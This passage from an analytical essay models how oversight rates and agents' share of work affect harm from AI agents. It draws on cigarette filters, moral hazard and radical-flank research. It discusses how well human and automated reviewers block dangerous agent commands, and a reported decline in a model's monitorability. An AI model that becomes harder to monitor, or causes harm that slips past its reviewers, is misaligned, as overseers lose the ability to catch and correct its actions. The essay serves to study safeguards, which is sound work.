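The best division of effort depends heavily on *k*, but the evidence for its value is poor. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and the automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent, so the two rates fall on opposite sides of 0.6. The values of *a* and *r* are no better known.

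A point of *k* and a point of *s* will also rarely cost the same. In the table's first row, a point of *k* prevents four and a half times as much harm as a point of *s*. Contesting would still be the better investment if each dollar moved *s* more than four and a half times as far as it moved *k*. That is unlikely when a technology is locked in, because a rival's backers have to pay more as the locked-in technology's lead grows. When agents are rare, a point of *s* prevents five times as much harm as a point of *k*.

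### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out benefits, so the rival would always be the better choice under it when *k* is below 0.6, even if agents cleared a backlog that staff would never reach. A company should accept agents if their extra benefit is greater than their extra harm, which is 2 per unit of work when *k* is 0.4.

H is an average, so growth in use can also cancel an improvement. If *k* rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with agents dominant, 45 per cent more work would return total harm to its original level. Users might also supervise agents less once they trusted the features, much as Peltzman thought drivers of safer cars took more risks.

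The value of *k* may also fall as agents become more capable. OpenAI's report of reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra is a warning of this. If agents do 90 per cent of the work when a new model cuts *k* from 0.6 to 0.3, harm rises from 4.0 to 6.7. If they do 70 per cent, harm also starts at 4.0 but rises only to 6.1. This gives some support to Aguirre's argument for early limits, since a company may find it hard to take work back from agents after the model has changed. But Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become better than people at catching problems, in which case *k* would rise.

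The average loss also doesn't reflect whether failures are linked. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their payroll records in a given year. If their failures are independent, about one company a year loses its records, and more than five almost never do so in the same year. If they all use the same agent with the same hidden flaw, there could instead be a 1 per cent chance that all 100 lose their records at once. The average loss is the same, but recovery would be much harder. Keeping some of the work with people limits the damage and preserves the skills needed to repair it, but the model doesn't include these benefits.

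### Cigarette filters

A feature that reassures people without protecting them can do harm, because it raises *s* while barely changing *k*. The cigarette filter is a well-documented example. *Illusion of filtration* (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, 2023) reports that filtered cigarettes grew from 1.4 per cent of American sales in 1952 to more than 40 per cent by the end of the decade, as smokers became worried about their health.

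Tobacco companies soon knew that filters might not help. In 1961 the research director of Philip Morris observed that people who switched to high-filtration cigarettes often smoked more of them to get the same delivery as before. A 1976 Brown & Williamson memo stated that smokers who had switched to filtered cigarettes to protect their health got at least as much nicotine and tar as they would have from unfiltered ones.

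In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful, as *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* recounts. Machines measured lower yields from filtered cigarettes, but smokers compensated with deeper and more frequent puffs. According to *Protecting public health and the environment*, the standard machine test strongly underestimates how much people inhale from filters with ventilation holes, and a Rotterdam court has accepted this.

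The official view has since reversed. The US Surgeon General and the National Cancer Institute have said that filters have not been proven to reduce harm to the average smoker, according to *Effects of Unfiltered Cigarettes on Smoking Behavior and Toxicant Exposure*, a clinical trial protocol. The World Health Organization (2025) calls filters a "deceitful marketing tool" that makes quitting harder. The American College of Chest Physicians says in *World No Tobacco Day 2026* (2026) that filters may increase the risk of one type of lung cancer because people inhale filtered smoke more deeply.

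However, studies since the 1960s have found lower rates of lung cancer and death among people who smoke filtered cigarettes. Cummings and colleagues suggest that this could be because filtered cigarettes contain less tobacco. In Philip Morris's records for 1960, six popular filtered brands averaged 0.87 grams of tobacco, compared with 0.98 grams for three unfiltered brands. Cummings and colleagues did not measure smokers' exposure or health, so the filter itself may still have helped a little. But if filters persuaded people to keep smoking, the harm could easily outweigh a small benefit per cigarette.

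The harm model shows how this could happen with agents. If agents without safety features do half the work, H is 7.0. Suppose a new feature prevents 5 per cent of the harm they cause, and reassured companies then give them 70 per cent of the work. H rises to 7.85. At that share of the work, the feature would have to prevent about 17 per cent of their harm to keep H at 7.0.

Cigarette filters did well in tests on a machine that always smoked the same way. Similarly, a demonstration in which an alert tester stops an agent is weak evidence that an employee who has already approved fifty requests that day would do the same. A funder should therefore ask for tests with ordinary users before paying to spread a feature.

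### Whether safeguards delay replacement

A feature that works can also delay something better. Economists call a related problem moral hazard, where people take more risks because they are protected. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* gives the example of a shopkeeper with good theft insurance who takes less care to lock up at night. Some people fear that the prospect of geoengineering would likewise weaken efforts to cut emissions.

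Chan and colleagues expect the same problem with rollbacks. If a bank or website will undo an agent's mistakes, the developer has less reason to prevent them and the user has less reason to watch. They suggest making users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss.

The danger is greater when the safeguard doesn't yet exist, as with new coal plants that rely on a promise of carbon capture. *Life in the hole*, a 2022 paper on removing carbon dioxide from the air, notes that many countries and companies count on future removal in their net-zero targets. At the time, nobody had deployed any removal technique on a large scale. Suppose a company hands agents 90 per cent of a job because a vendor has promised features that would raise *k* to 0.6. If *k* stays at 0.1, H will be 8.5 instead of the expected 4.0.

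But refusing a partial remedy has drawbacks too. *Delaying carbon dioxide removal in the European Union* warns that postponing removal puts climate targets at risk, because the models that limit warming to 1.5°C rely on removal as well as deep cuts in emissions. In *Public perceptions on carbon removal from focus groups in 22 countries*, a few groups thought that removal might buy time, and a small number objected that it did not address the underlying causes. With agents, a company can reduce the danger by giving them more access only after tests show that the promised feature works.

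Pressure to replace a design can also bring safeguards sooner. American carmakers campaigned for seat-belt laws in the 1980s, hoping to escape a rule requiring automatic protection. Aguirre's liability proposal might have a similar effect, since developers could avoid strict liability by adding strong controls.

### Whether radical critics help moderate ones

Movements often contain a moderate group and a more extreme one, which sociologists call a radical flank. The flank might make the moderates look reasonable, or it might discredit the whole movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested these possibilities in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total.

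Participants in the climate experiment first read about a group called Climate Action Today. In some versions, the group had a moderate aim, to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and in others a radical one, to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its tactics also varied, from peaceful marches to damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Participants then all read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

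Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it used peaceful ones. The difference is about a seventh of a standard deviation, and the animal-rights experiment found an effect of similar size. Radical tactics made the moderate group seem less extreme by comparison, and people identified with the moderates more. Radical aims did not reliably change support for the moderates. The other group lost support if either its tactics or its aims were extreme.

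This gives little reason to hope that calls to ban autonomous agents will win support for better safeguards. Mitchell and Aguirre pursue their ambitious aims by publishing arguments, and in these experiments ambitious aims alone did not help the moderates. Violence helped them slightly, but no responsible funder would support it.

The effect may also be weaker outside an experiment. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast, and nobody was trying to convince them that the groups were the same. Other results are mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports experiments on a British campaign over university catering and an American campaign against fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British case and lowered support for the radicals in the American one. In six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer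 and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests made people identify less with a movement, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

All these studies measured public opinion, but companies and regulators make most decisions about agents. An industry may react very differently to a radical demand, as the car trade did to Cincinnati's petition for speed governors.
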